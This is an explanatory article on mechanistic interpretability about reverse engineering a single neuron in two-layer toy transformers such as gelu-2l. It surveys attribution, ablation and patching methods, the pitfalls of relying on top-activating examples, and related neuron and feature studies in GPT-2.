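# Reverse engineering a neuron in a toy transformer with two or more layers

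## What the problem asks and what would count as solving it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a trained neural network's weights carry out, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. In December 2022 one of them, Neel Nanda, published a list called "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". Problem 1.5 is to work out rigorously what one neuron does in a small language model with at least two layers.

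### The parts of a transformer

A GPT-style language model takes text as input and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000. The model first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, and then keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream. These models are transformers, and each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its output back in. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at each position into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are very nearly a sum too. They are not exactly a sum because a step called LayerNorm rescales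 the vector each time a component reads it.

Only attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses separate weight matrices to determine which positions to read from and what to copy. To determine where to read, it computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including that one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the results into attention weights that add up to one. To determine what to copy, it computes a value vector at each of those positions, averages them using the attention weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, a head might put most of its attention weight on the previous token and copy that token's identity to the current position.

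Neurons belong to the MLP, which handles each position on its own. A neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, a nonlinear function f, and a vector of output weights, w_out. If r is the (rescaled) residual stream and b a constant, the neuron adds

f(w_in · r + b) × w_out

to the stream. The number inside the brackets is the pre-activation. In most of the models discussed here f is GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero. It does not squash them completely: GELU(−1) is about −0.16 and GELU(−2) about −0.05, so a neuron that looks silent may still be writing a little of its output with the sign reversed.

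Researchers often use three tests. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average and measures what changes. Activation patching copies one activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the answer changes. Since nothing else was altered, a change in the answer is evidence that the activation caused it. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to find which tokens' logits it raised or lowered directly, excluding any effect through later components.

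A neuron would be fairly easy to describe if it stood for one feature, which Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* loosely defines as a property of the input, such as being Python code. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated features. One cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, with some interference between features. To undo this mixing, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

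### Problem 1.5 and the toy models

Problem 1.5 is a single line that begins "Ditto for 2L or larger models", where 2L means two-layer, and then asks "can you rigorously reverse engineer a neuron there?" "Ditto" refers to a series of earlier problems about one-layer models. Nanda rated problem 1.5 as C* on a difficulty scale from A to D, and its one-layer counterpart, problem 1.1, as B–C*. There was little to build on even for one-layer models, since Nanda remarked at the time that the field lacked "a single published example of a fully understood transformer neuron".

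Nanda trained and released twelve toy language models to accompany the problems. Anyone can load them through TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and editing a model's activations. There are three kinds of model, each in versions with one, two, three and four layers. All have a residual stream 512 numbers wide and were trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Four have only attention heads and so contain no neurons. Of the other eight, six have two or more layers and fall under problem 1.5.

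Three of those six use GELU and three use SoLU, a function that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by a softmax taken over the whole layer, and a LayerNorm follows. The texts that activate a SoLU neuron may well show a cleaner pattern, but its output depends on the pre-activations of every neuron in the layer, which makes it harder to analyse from the weights. A GELU neuron's output depends only on its own pre-activation, which is a good reason to start with gelu-2l, the two-layer GELU model, as most later work has done.

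Nanda also built Neuroscope, a website with a page for each neuron in these and some other models, showing the twenty texts on which the neuron fires most strongly. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes it as offering little beyond those texts and as out of date for newer models. The lack of other information matters a good deal here, but the site's age hardly matters because the toy models have not changed.

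Jay Bailey's public spreadsheet for tracking progress on the list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, phrases problem 1.5 more loosely as "How far can you get deeply reverse engineering a neuron". Its separate page for this group of problems, *Toy language models*, has the same wording. The phrase comes from problem 1.1, and the word "rigorously" has been dropped. Any partial result answers this question, whereas Nanda's version has a yes-or-no answer.

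A copy of the spreadsheet stored in March 2026 lists no existing work for problem 1.5. This is weak evidence that none exists, because entries depend on volunteers reporting their results and a text copy of a web page can lose a bare link. The row for problem 2.4, on how a model completes three-letter acronyms, is also empty, although *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes a circuit of eight attention heads that does this task in GPT-2 Small.

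### What a second layer takes away

Even in a one-layer model, a neuron depends on attention, because the heads run before the MLP and copy information to the neuron's position. But those heads read only the embeddings, so once the attention weights are known, everything they deliver can be traced to particular tokens in the prompt. The neuron's output is simpler still, because no later layer can use it. When the neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the logits, scaled by its activation, and multiplying w_out by the unembedding gives that vector. Nanda singled out this direct route to the logits as the reason one-layer models are particularly easy.

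Adding a second layer removes both conveniences, but from different neurons. A first-layer neuron still has a simple input, but second-layer heads can move its output to other positions, and second-layer neurons can combine it with other inputs. A second-layer neuron still writes directly to the logits, but its input is harder to analyze because the heads that feed it read a stream that already includes the outputs of first-layer heads and neurons.

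When one component uses another's output in this way, researchers call it composition. The best-known case is the induction head, which needs at least two layers. In a text that mentions "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry", a first-layer head at "Potter" copies in the information that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", a second-layer head attends to the position carrying that information, which is "Potter", and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. Because this mechanism works for almost any pair of tokens, a second-layer neuron that relies on such a head could respond to repetition itself, and no list of trigger words would describe it.

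### What the top examples hide

The quickest way to form a view of a neuron is to read its strongest examples on Neuroscope and look for what they share, but that view can be badly wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron for which any one of three text collections would have supported a confident but wrong label. It was neuron 221 in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions. On a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and described a historical event. On novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

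The neuron was not an outlier. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were top examples and which were random draws. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. But they also found one for 27 of 33 directions picked at random in the model's activation space, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that the neuron itself is special. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space and similar sentences sit close together within it, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction tend to be alike.

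Those "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final-layer output, not hidden units of an MLP. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates individually, so they should behave rather like random directions. The figures therefore don't show how often a neuron in a toy model is misleading. The warning about method still applies, though, and the same thing may well happen in the toy models, which were trained on a mix of web text and Python. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a proposal to check this.

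Taking top examples from the full range of a model's training text helps, but leaves a second gap because these examples don't show what a neuron does at lower activations. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may escape the illusion, partly because each is tied to one predicted token and partly because their top examples come from at least two sections of a varied corpus. It leaves the study of those neurons outside their maximum activation range to future work.

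Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose function showed in its weaker activations. The neuron is in OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and its output weights point towards the word "again". Its largest positive activations show no obvious pattern. The cases where "again" was a likely next word were among its smaller positive activations, which a list of the strongest would have missed. The neuron is gated, with two sets of input weights. The toy models have no gated neurons, so the exact mechanism cannot recur in them, but there is little reason to assume that a GELU neuron's weak activations can be ignored.

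### A standard for "rigorously"

Nanda's post does not define "reverse engineering". *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* comes closest, calling reverse engineering the weights the "gold-standard of evidence" and describing interventions such as patching as somewhat less rigorous but far easier to apply to large models. Two neighbouring problems are more concrete. In Problem 1.8, the solver tests whether a regular expression or other code can match a neuron's behaviour by running the code on a lot of text and comparing the two. In Problem 1.2, the solver starts with a neuron that seems to represent some feature, calculates from the embeddings and attention heads which direction in the residual stream should signal that feature, and compares this direction with the neuron's input weights.

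Together with 1.5, these two problems suggest a four-part standard, though Nanda did not propose it as a test.

1. A rule predicts when the neuron fires on ordinary text, and roughly how strongly, weak firing included.
2. A derivation gets the neuron's input weights from what earlier components write to the residual stream.
3. An account of the output says which later components use it and what it does to the prediction.
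4. Interventions confirm the story on the input side and on the output side.

Suppose a first-layer neuron in a two-layer model seems to fire on "ice cream". The rule for when it fires can be written in a few lines of code. Wrongly predicting that the neuron fires on "whipped cream" counts against the rule as much as failing to predict that it fires on "ice cream". Small details of tokenisation can also make a plausible rule wrong. If a name splits into four tokens, the neuron may depend on only three of them, and deleting the whole name will not show that it ignores one.

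For the derivation, we would expect w_in to line up with the embedding of "cream" plus whatever a head writes when it copies "ice" from one position back, though the match will not be perfect. How much of the pre-activation may go unexplained is a matter of judgment, but a solution should report the amount. Problem 1.2 also includes a tip that the task should be too hard for simple statistics about pairs of words.

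Direct logit attribution might show that the neuron raises the logits for "sundae" and "cone". In a one-layer model, that would fully explain the neuron's output. In a model with more layers, a second-layer head could also move the neuron's information to a later sentence about dessert, and a solution that covered only the direct effect on the logits would miss this.

Interventions then test the whole explanation. Ablating the head that supposedly supplies "ice" should reduce the neuron's activation. Patching that head's output from an "ice cream" prompt into a "whipped cream" prompt should make the neuron fire, and ablating the neuron should lower the model's score for "sundae" where the neuron matters according to the rule. However, a component can matter even where removing it seems to do little. In GPT-2 Small, when researchers ablated certain heads that copy names, other heads in later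 layers changed their behaviour and compensated for much of the effect.

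## Tracing a neuron's input and output through two layers

### Choosing the layer

A solver working on gelu-2l first has to choose between a first-layer neuron, whose input is simple, and a second-layer neuron, whose output is simple. For a first-layer neuron, much of the work is finding out how the second-layer heads use its output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways a head can use the output of an earlier component. In query composition, the output alters the head's query, which changes where the head attends from the current position. In key composition, it alters a key, which changes how strongly later positions attend to this one. In value composition, it alters what the head copies without changing the attention weights.

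Only value composition gives a simple result for a neuron. The head turns the neuron's w_out into the fixed vector W_OV w_out, scaled by the neuron's activation and the attention weight, where W_OV is the head's value matrix followed by its output matrix. Query and key composition act through a softmax, so their effect depends on every other position the head could attend to.

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer model that had attention heads but no neurons. Its induction heads relied on key composition, while paths in which one head copied what another had already copied contributed little to the model's performance. Neurons may well use the heads differently, so a solver should check all three kinds of composition (query, key and value).

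Tracing a second-layer neuron's input means tracing first-layer neurons as well, so a second-layer neuron shows the whole procedure.

### The pre-activation as a sum

By the time a second-layer neuron reads the residual stream, five kinds of vector have gone into it. If σ is the LayerNorm scale at that position, the pre-activation is

b + w_in · (token + position + first-layer heads + first-layer neurons + second-layer heads) / σ

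leaving out the constant bias vectors that the layers also add. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, everything except the division amounts to a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into w_in and b. That leaves σ, a single number shared by every term in the brackets.

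Because the dot product distributes over the sum, each component makes its own signed contribution. A first-layer neuron n with activation a_n contributes a_n × (w_in · w_out,n) / σ. The dot product w_in · w_out,n depends only on the weights and measures how strongly neuron n excites or inhibits the neuron under study.

A head's output is a sum over source positions, so its contribution can be split further by position. The term for position j is A_j × W_OV x_j, where A_j is the attention weight on position j and x_j is the residual stream there, rescaled by LayerNorm. The dot product of this term with w_in, divided by σ, is the amount the head adds to the neuron's input from position j.

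The attention weight alone is not a reliable measure of that amount. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and that the value vectors there are small. Such a head can place nearly all its attention on one position and move almost nothing from it.

x_j is the sum of what the token embedding, the position embedding, the first-layer heads and the first-layer neurons add to the stream at position j, so each amount can be split further into contributions from these sources.

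### Counting the paths

gelu-2l has a residual stream of width 512. With the usual 64 dimensions per head and an MLP four times as wide as the stream, each layer has 8 heads and 2,048 neurons. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and we trace the neuron at the last one.

In a one-layer model with 8 heads and 100 positions to attend to, a neuron's pre-activation has 1,602 terms, ignoring biases. Two come from the current token and its position. The other 1,600 come from the heads, since each head can contribute a token term and a position term for each of the 100 positions. A first-layer neuron in gelu-2l has the same number of terms.

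After the first layer, the residual stream at each position has 2,058 parts: a token embedding, a position embedding, 8 head outputs and 2,048 neuron outputs. A second-layer neuron receives all of these directly from its own position, and each of the 8 second-layer heads can bring it another 2,058 from each of 100 positions. That makes 2,058 + 8 × 100 × 2,058, or about 1.65 million, contributions to the neuron's input. Splitting the first-layer heads by source position too would raise the total to about 2.3 million.

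More than 99 per cent of the 1.65 million terms come from first-layer neurons. Counted the same way, a two-layer model without MLPs would have only 8,010 terms, so the sum is long mostly because of the first MLP, not the extra set of heads.

There are far fewer separate weights to understand, because a head applies the same matrices at every position. Elhage and colleagues show how to read them in the one-layer case. Multiplying the embeddings by w_in gives a list of how strongly each vocabulary token excites the neuron when it appears at the neuron's own position. Passing the embeddings through a head's W_OV first gives a second list, for tokens that head attends to. With 8 heads, a neuron has nine lists, one for each head plus the first. An "ice cream" neuron should have "cream" near the top of the first list, and "ice" near the top of the list for a head that attends to the previous token.

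A second-layer neuron has 81 lists: one direct, 16 for single heads, and 64 for pairs in which a second-layer head copies what a first-layer head has copied. It also has 18,432 weights from first-layer neurons, some acting directly and the rest through second-layer heads. The solver can learn little from these weights before working out what the first-layer neurons respond to.

Token lists also become less reliable with depth, because earlier layers change how the stream represents a token. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) addresses this by measuring each token's representation separately at each layer. The method puts each candidate token into the same position in many texts, records the vector that enters the layer's MLP, and averages over the texts. In a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, whether links between components showed up depended on the choice of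 representation. When Oskin scored the earlier component through the unembedding and the later one with the token vectors measured at its own layer, the correlation was −0.02. Scoring both with the later layer's vectors raised it to 0.28. One layer of processing may distort the lists less than several do, but the measurement takes little enough compute in gelu-2l to be worth making anyway.

### What the sum holds fixed

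The sum equals the neuron's pre-activation, up to rounding, on the prompt used to compute it. It treats the attention weights, the LayerNorm scales and the first-layer activations as constants, fixed at their values on that prompt. Elhage and colleagues describe fixing the attention weights as running the model twice, recording where every head attends on the first run and imposing those patterns on the second. With attention fixed this way, the logits of a model with no MLPs are a linear function of the tokens, if LayerNorm is ignored.

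A neuron's input cannot be traced linearly back through a GELU layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) studies features in gelu-2l and also traces attention features in GPT-2 Small back through earlier layers by freezing attention and LayerNorm. Its tool follows only links between attention layers, because no linear step leads back through an MLP. Someone tracing a second-layer neuron meets the same obstacle at the first MLP. The sum identifies which first-layer neurons contributed, but the solver must then analyze each important one separately, as a GELU applied to a sum of 1,602 terms. Transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP layers, are one way to avoid this, but the solver then studies the substitute instead of the original layer.

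Treating attention patterns as fixed can leave out the most important part of a mechanism. Suppose a second-layer neuron fires when an induction head has copied "Potter" to the second "Harry". The sum would show a large contribution from the induction head, coming from the position of "Potter" and originating in that token's embedding. Ablating the first-layer head that marked "Potter" as following "Harry" could stop the neuron from firing, but that head might contribute almost nothing to the sum, because it acted through the key and so affected only where the induction head attended.

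In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Their earlier method, which froze attention, traced the prediction to the first "Sally" but didn't show why the heads had attended there.

They address this by writing the query and the key as sums, which turns the attention score before the softmax into a sum over pairs of terms, one from the query and one from the key. For "Sally", the important pairs involved features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

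In gelu-2l, a second-layer head's query and key each have 2,058 parts, so a single score between two positions is a sum of about 4.2 million pairwise terms. Kamath and colleagues use features from sparse autoencoders, which leave far fewer active parts on each side. Explaining one score completely still doesn't explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at other positions too. A position can lose half its weight when another position reaches the same score, even if the query and its own key stay the same.

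A solver can test how much the pre-activation depends on the frozen quantities by changing one word of the prompt, predicting the new pre-activation from the frozen sum, and comparing the prediction with the value from an ordinary run. The solver can then find where the error comes from by letting the attention weights, the scales and the first-layer activations vary one at a time.

### A worked example

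In this example with invented numbers, a second-layer neuron receives +0.4 from the current token, +1.1 from the first-layer MLP, +2.0 from head A and −0.5 from head B. Its bias is −1.0, and any other contributions are negligible. The pre-activation is therefore 2.0, which GELU turns into an activation of about 1.95. We can then remove some of the contributions while holding the rest fixed.

| Contribution removed | Pre-activation | Activation | Activation lost |
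|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.95 | – |
| Head A | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| First-layer MLP | 0.9 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| Both | −1.1 | −0.15 | 2.10 |

The two separate losses add up to 3.17, but removing both contributions lowers the activation by only 2.10. Without head A's contribution, the neuron is already inactive, and GELU is nearly flat below zero, so also removing the MLP's contribution changes little. For the same reason, how much of the activation is attributed to the MLP depends on the order in which the contributions are added. Adding the MLP's contribution before head A's raises the activation by 0.15, while adding it afterwards raises it by 1.22. Contributions add up only in the pre-activation, so a solution should report them there and give ablation results separately.

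GELU can reverse the sign of an effect. Its minimum output is about −0.17, at an input near −0.75. Extra inhibition that lowers the neuron's input from −0.75 to −2 therefore raises its output to about −0.05. The change is small, but it matters when explaining weak firing.

Real ablations also change quantities that the table holds fixed. Deleting head A changes the length of the residual stream and hence σ. If σ fell by a tenth, the remaining contributions would grow from 1.0 to 1.11, and the pre-activation would be 0.11 instead of zero. Deleting a second-layer head has no other side effect, since heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's outputs. Deleting the first-layer MLP disturbs much more, because heads A and B both read its output.

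A head's usual contribution also matters. If head A contributes about +1.9 on almost any text, its +2.0 here does little to explain why the neuron fired on this prompt, and replacing the head's output with its average would barely change the neuron's activation.

How many contributions a solver needs to list depends on whether they let positive and negative contributions cancel. With signs kept and the bias left out, the four contributions in the example sum to 3.0, and head A and the MLP are enough to reach 90 per cent of that. If the solver ignores signs, the total is 4.0 and reaching 90 per cent takes three of the four. The difference can be much larger in a real model. In Oskin's 12-layer model, about a dozen earlier components reached 90 per cent of a neuron's input with signs kept, but it took many thousands with signs ignored.

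Oskin argues that the signed count is the right one for a model's prediction, since most of the opposing contributions come from the general upkeep of the residual stream. For a neuron, the short list is encouraging, but the thousands of omitted contributions that nearly cancel on one prompt might not cancel on the next. A solver should therefore check that the same dozen components still predict the pre-activation on new text.

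### From the activation to the prediction

Direct logit attribution is enough to find a second-layer neuron's effect on the logits, as long as the solver also divides by the final LayerNorm scale. The learned weights of that LayerNorm fold into the unembedding as before.

Measuring the effect by ablation can mislead, because removing a component shrinks the residual stream and the final LayerNorm then enlarges what remains. Oskin therefore measures the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit. This gap doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount. In some of the models Oskin tested, the raw logit and this gap gave opposite results up to 45 per cent of the time on whether a removal had helped or harmed the prediction.

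Tracing a first-layer neuron requires the same calculation, followed by a search through the second layer. The dot products of its w_out with the input weights of all 2,048 second-layer neurons show which of them it could excite or inhibit at its own position. Multiplying w_out by each head's W_OV shows what the head would write to other positions, and multiplying it by the query and key matrices shows how the neuron could change where the head attends. These products only identify candidates, because a large weight into a second-layer neuron that is inactive whenever the first-layer neuron fires will have almost no effect. The solver still has to patch the likely routes one at a time on real text.

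A neuron's effects along each route may not add up to the effect of removing it. When Oskin deleted the components that contributed most to a prediction, the target's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of their summed contributions, because the remaining components behaved differently. In a two-layer model, this problem should be largely confined to the first layer, since removing a second-layer neuron can't change the output of any other head or neuron.

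### Why SoLU neurons are harder to trace

A SoLU neuron's pre-activation is the same kind of sum as a GELU neuron's, but its activation function makes its output harder to trace. GELU(x) is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x). *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer to make strongly activated neurons suppress the others.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, the first with a pre-activation of 4 and the rest with 0. SoLU gives the first neuron an activation of about 3.8. If the second neuron's pre-activation also rises to 4, the first neuron's activation drops to about 2.0, although its own pre-activation is still 4.

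The extra LayerNorm that follows divides by the spread of activations across the layer. This cancels the softmax's denominator exactly, so the result is the same as applying LayerNorm to x × exp(x). The neurons still depend on each other through the average and spread that LayerNorm computes. In the four-neuron example, ignoring LayerNorm's learned weights, the first neuron's final value falls from 1.73 to 1.00. Tracing a second-layer neuron in solu-2l therefore also requires freezing the average and spread of the first layer's activations, and a change to one first-layer neuron can alter the contributions of all the others.

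SoLU made neurons look easier to interpret. In most of the model sizes tested, evaluators who spent a minute or two on each neuron found a plausible explanation for about 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models. Elhage and colleagues later lost some confidence in this measure because the evaluators saw only text that activated the neurons strongly.

They also read the activations before the extra LayerNorm, whereas w_out multiplies the values after it. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated text was much more common among the weaker activations after the LayerNorm than among those before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but the result fits the mathematics, because LayerNorm scales a layer's activations back up when they are all small. A rule that fits the values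 before LayerNorm may therefore miss part of the neuron's output to the rest of the model.

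## Neurons and features traced in the two-layer toy model and GPT-2

No published study appears to trace a single neuron from input to output in gelu-2l, solu-2l, or any of the toy models with three or four layers. The closest work on gelu-2l studies features of an attention layer's output. Work on neurons has mostly used GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that includes GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, and GPT-2 Large, with 36. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) described many neurons in a six-layer SoLU model, but it generated the descriptions automatically from the text that activates each neuron, so they address only the first part of the four-part standard, the rule for when a neuron fires.

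### Features in gelu-2l

In 2024 Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of gelu-2l's second attention layer. About 12 features were active at a time, and the team judged 83 per cent of a sample of 30 interpretable. The reconstruction preserved 87 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured by loss. The team then studied a few features in much the way problem 1.5 describes for a neuron. A feature's activation before the nonlinearity is a dot product with the heads' outputs, so it splits into one term per head, as part of a neuron's pre-activation does.

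One feature fires when an earlier phrase makes "board" the likely next token, for example at the second "mother" in a text that has already mentioned a "motherboard". Head 1.6, an induction head in the second layer, accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in this feature's activation. Most of the head's contribution comes from earlier "board" tokens. To find out what makes the head attend to those tokens, Kissane and colleagues changed "motherboard" to "chalkboard" in a prompt and patched activations between the two versions in both directions. They found that the feature requires the output of head 0.2, a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, as the usual account of induction predicts. They did not have time to work out the rest of the upstream circuit.

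When the team ablated the feature, 82 per cent of the increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token. Most of the effect went directly to the logits, and a smaller part went through the second MLP. The team measured the size of that smaller part but did not investigate which neurons were responsible. A study of a second-layer neuron would begin by identifying them.

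The rule for when the feature fires did less well. Kissane and colleagues wrote code to detect the "board" pattern and ran it on a million tokens. Its output had a correlation of only 0.50 with the feature's activation, so it explained a quarter of the variance. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the code outputs only yes or no, while the activation varies in strength. But many of the feature's weaker activations occurred where the code found no pattern. In 68 other places, the pattern was present but the feature did not fire. The team checked all 68 by hand and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token. The rule was evidently too crude, and a better one would have to account for competing repetitions.

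A second feature fires in questions that begin with "Which". Several heads contribute to it, mainly by copying information from the word "Which". Patching showed that the first MLP's output at that word mattered much more than the first attention layer's. A separate autoencoder trained on that MLP narrowed the source to one learned feature, which seems to fire on the word "Which". It is still unknown which of the MLP's 2,048 neurons produce that feature.

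If the "board" feature were a neuron, this work would satisfy most of the third part of the standard. It would also satisfy the fourth, since the team intervened on both sides. It would fall short on the rule and on the derivation from the weights. It still helps anyone attempting problem 1.5, because it shows what head 1.6 supplies. The team found 586 features that depend mainly on this head, and 450 of them behaved like induction for a particular token. A second-layer neuron that gets a large contribution from head 1.6 probably reads one or more of these signals.

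*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) followed the output of one first-layer head through the later layers of the four-layer model gelu-4l on 300 samples of training text, and found that later components erase it from the residual stream. If second-layer heads in gelu-2l do the same to a first-layer neuron's output, the neuron's output weights will suggest a direct effect on the logits that the second layer cancels.

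### Neurons that predict one word

In 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo isolated a neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes the token "an". They used a prompt about picking an apple, for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent, and a second prompt with "lemon" in place of "apple", for which it preferred "a". Copying the activation of neuron 892 in the 32nd layer from the apple run into the lemon run restored 50 per cent of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Patching the layer's whole MLP restored 49 per cent, so the layer's other neurons made no net contribution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* later built on this result.

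The neuron produces this effect through its output weights. Their dot product with the embedding of "an" is far larger than with the embeddings of unrelated tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the neuron directly raises the logit of "an". Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly the neuron fired, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

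They only briefly examined the input side, the more interesting half of the problem, by plotting how closely the residual stream lined up with the neuron's input weights after each layer. "It fires when 'an' is about to come next" describes the neuron by its own effect. A rule about the input would have to specify how the model gets from "apple" to knowing that the next word starts with a vowel sound. The neuron meets the third part of the standard fairly well and the output half of the fourth, although the 50 per cent figure comes from a single pair of prompts.

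In 2024, Neo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez studied the inputs to many neurons of this kind. They selected the 40 neurons in each of GPT-2 Large's last five layers whose output weights matched some token most strongly. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most. They then scored every attention head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, which is the head's term in the pre-activation sum before division by the LayerNorm scale. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average. They focused on heads that were active on between a quarter and three quarters of a neuron's prompts, because comparing the prompts where a head is active with those where it is inactive hints at what the head contributes.

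For a neuron that predicts "as", one head was active on phrases like "as early as" and "as high as" but not on "such as" or "so long as". A neuron that predicts "number" had one head for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another for phrases like "passport number". A one-line label for such a neuron leaves out that different heads activate it in different contexts, so a good rule may need several clauses.

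These examples are better than the average. Neo, Cohen and Barez had GPT-4 explain each head from the two groups of prompts, then use the explanation to predict whether the head would be active on each of ten new prompts. The mean score was 0.575, while guessing would give about 0.5. Randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had high scores less often, so there is some signal, but most of the explanations predicted very little. This is partly because GPT-4 failed to recognise heads that were active when a phrase was repeated, a pattern that a person who knows about induction would spot quickly.

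An ablation gave clearer statistics. Setting a head's output to zero lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was not. The difference was significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻²³, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities, possibly because other heads compensated. The test measured the token's probability and not the neuron's activation, so a head that raised the probability of "as" without acting through the neuron would also have passed. Recording the neuron's activation in the same runs would have shown whether the head affected the neuron.

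This therefore derives only the last step. It identifies which heads feed a neuron on a given prompt but does not explain how those heads, about 30 layers up, compute their outputs.

Some late neurons have less tidy effects than promoting one word. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined how the model completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Few neurons mattered, and each raised the scores of some years and lowered those of others. No single neuron computed the comparison. Each only scales one fixed output vector, so the right pattern for each start year has to come from adding the outputs of several neurons. A complete and correct account of one such neuron's output would therefore still not explain the behaviour it contributes to.

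### Deriving a first-layer neuron's input from the weights

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used the weights of GPT-2 Small to predict which kinds of text should excite a first-layer neuron. This is hard because a head's attention to one token depends on all the others. Gibson removed this dependence for some heads with a series of approximations.

A first-layer key comes from a token embedding plus a position embedding, which LayerNorm then rescales together. Gibson replaces it with a sum of two separate parts, one for the token and one for the position. This typically moves about 5 per cent of a head's attention to the wrong positions. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the sum becomes a product. For a given current token and position, the attention to position i is

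p_i × c(x_i) / D

where p_i depends only on the position, c(x_i) depends only on the token there, and D is the total of these products over all positions.

D is the only part that still depends on the whole text. For a head that spreads its attention widely, and whose scores depend only weakly on the tokens, D averages over so many tokens that it hardly varies between texts with a similar mix of words. Gibson therefore measures D on a single "calibration text" and treats it as a constant. Six of the twelve first-layer heads are suitable, and their position weights are similar enough for one shared set to serve for all six. Multiplying their outputs by a neuron's input weights gives a number s(t) for every token t in the vocabulary. The predicted contribution of the surrounding text to the neuron's pre-activation is then just

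Σ p_i × s(x_i)

a running tally in which each token counts for or against the neuron firing, with nearer tokens counting for more.

For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "UK", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "whilst", and the lowest-scoring include "color", "center", "mom", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron evidently separates Commonwealth from American English, and the lowest-scoring tokens matter as much as the highest. The neuron did not fire on the calibration text, so the label cannot be an accident of that text. Gibson also did not need a collection of top examples, which makes this approach much less prone to the kind of illusion found in BERT.

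Gibson tested the approximation on 1,000 random web texts by comparing the predicted contribution with the true one. The median correlation across the context-sensitive neurons was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. Neither figure is specific to neuron 704. A correlation that high would leave only about 10 per cent unexplained if the predictions had the right scale and offset, so some of the error is probably systematic. In one of Gibson's examples, the method consistently underestimates the input to a neuron that fires on religious text. Common function words appear in the Bible at an unusual rate, which changes D. Program code is unusual in the same way. Since a fifth of gelu-2l's training text was Python, a solver working on that model would probably want a separate calibration text for code.

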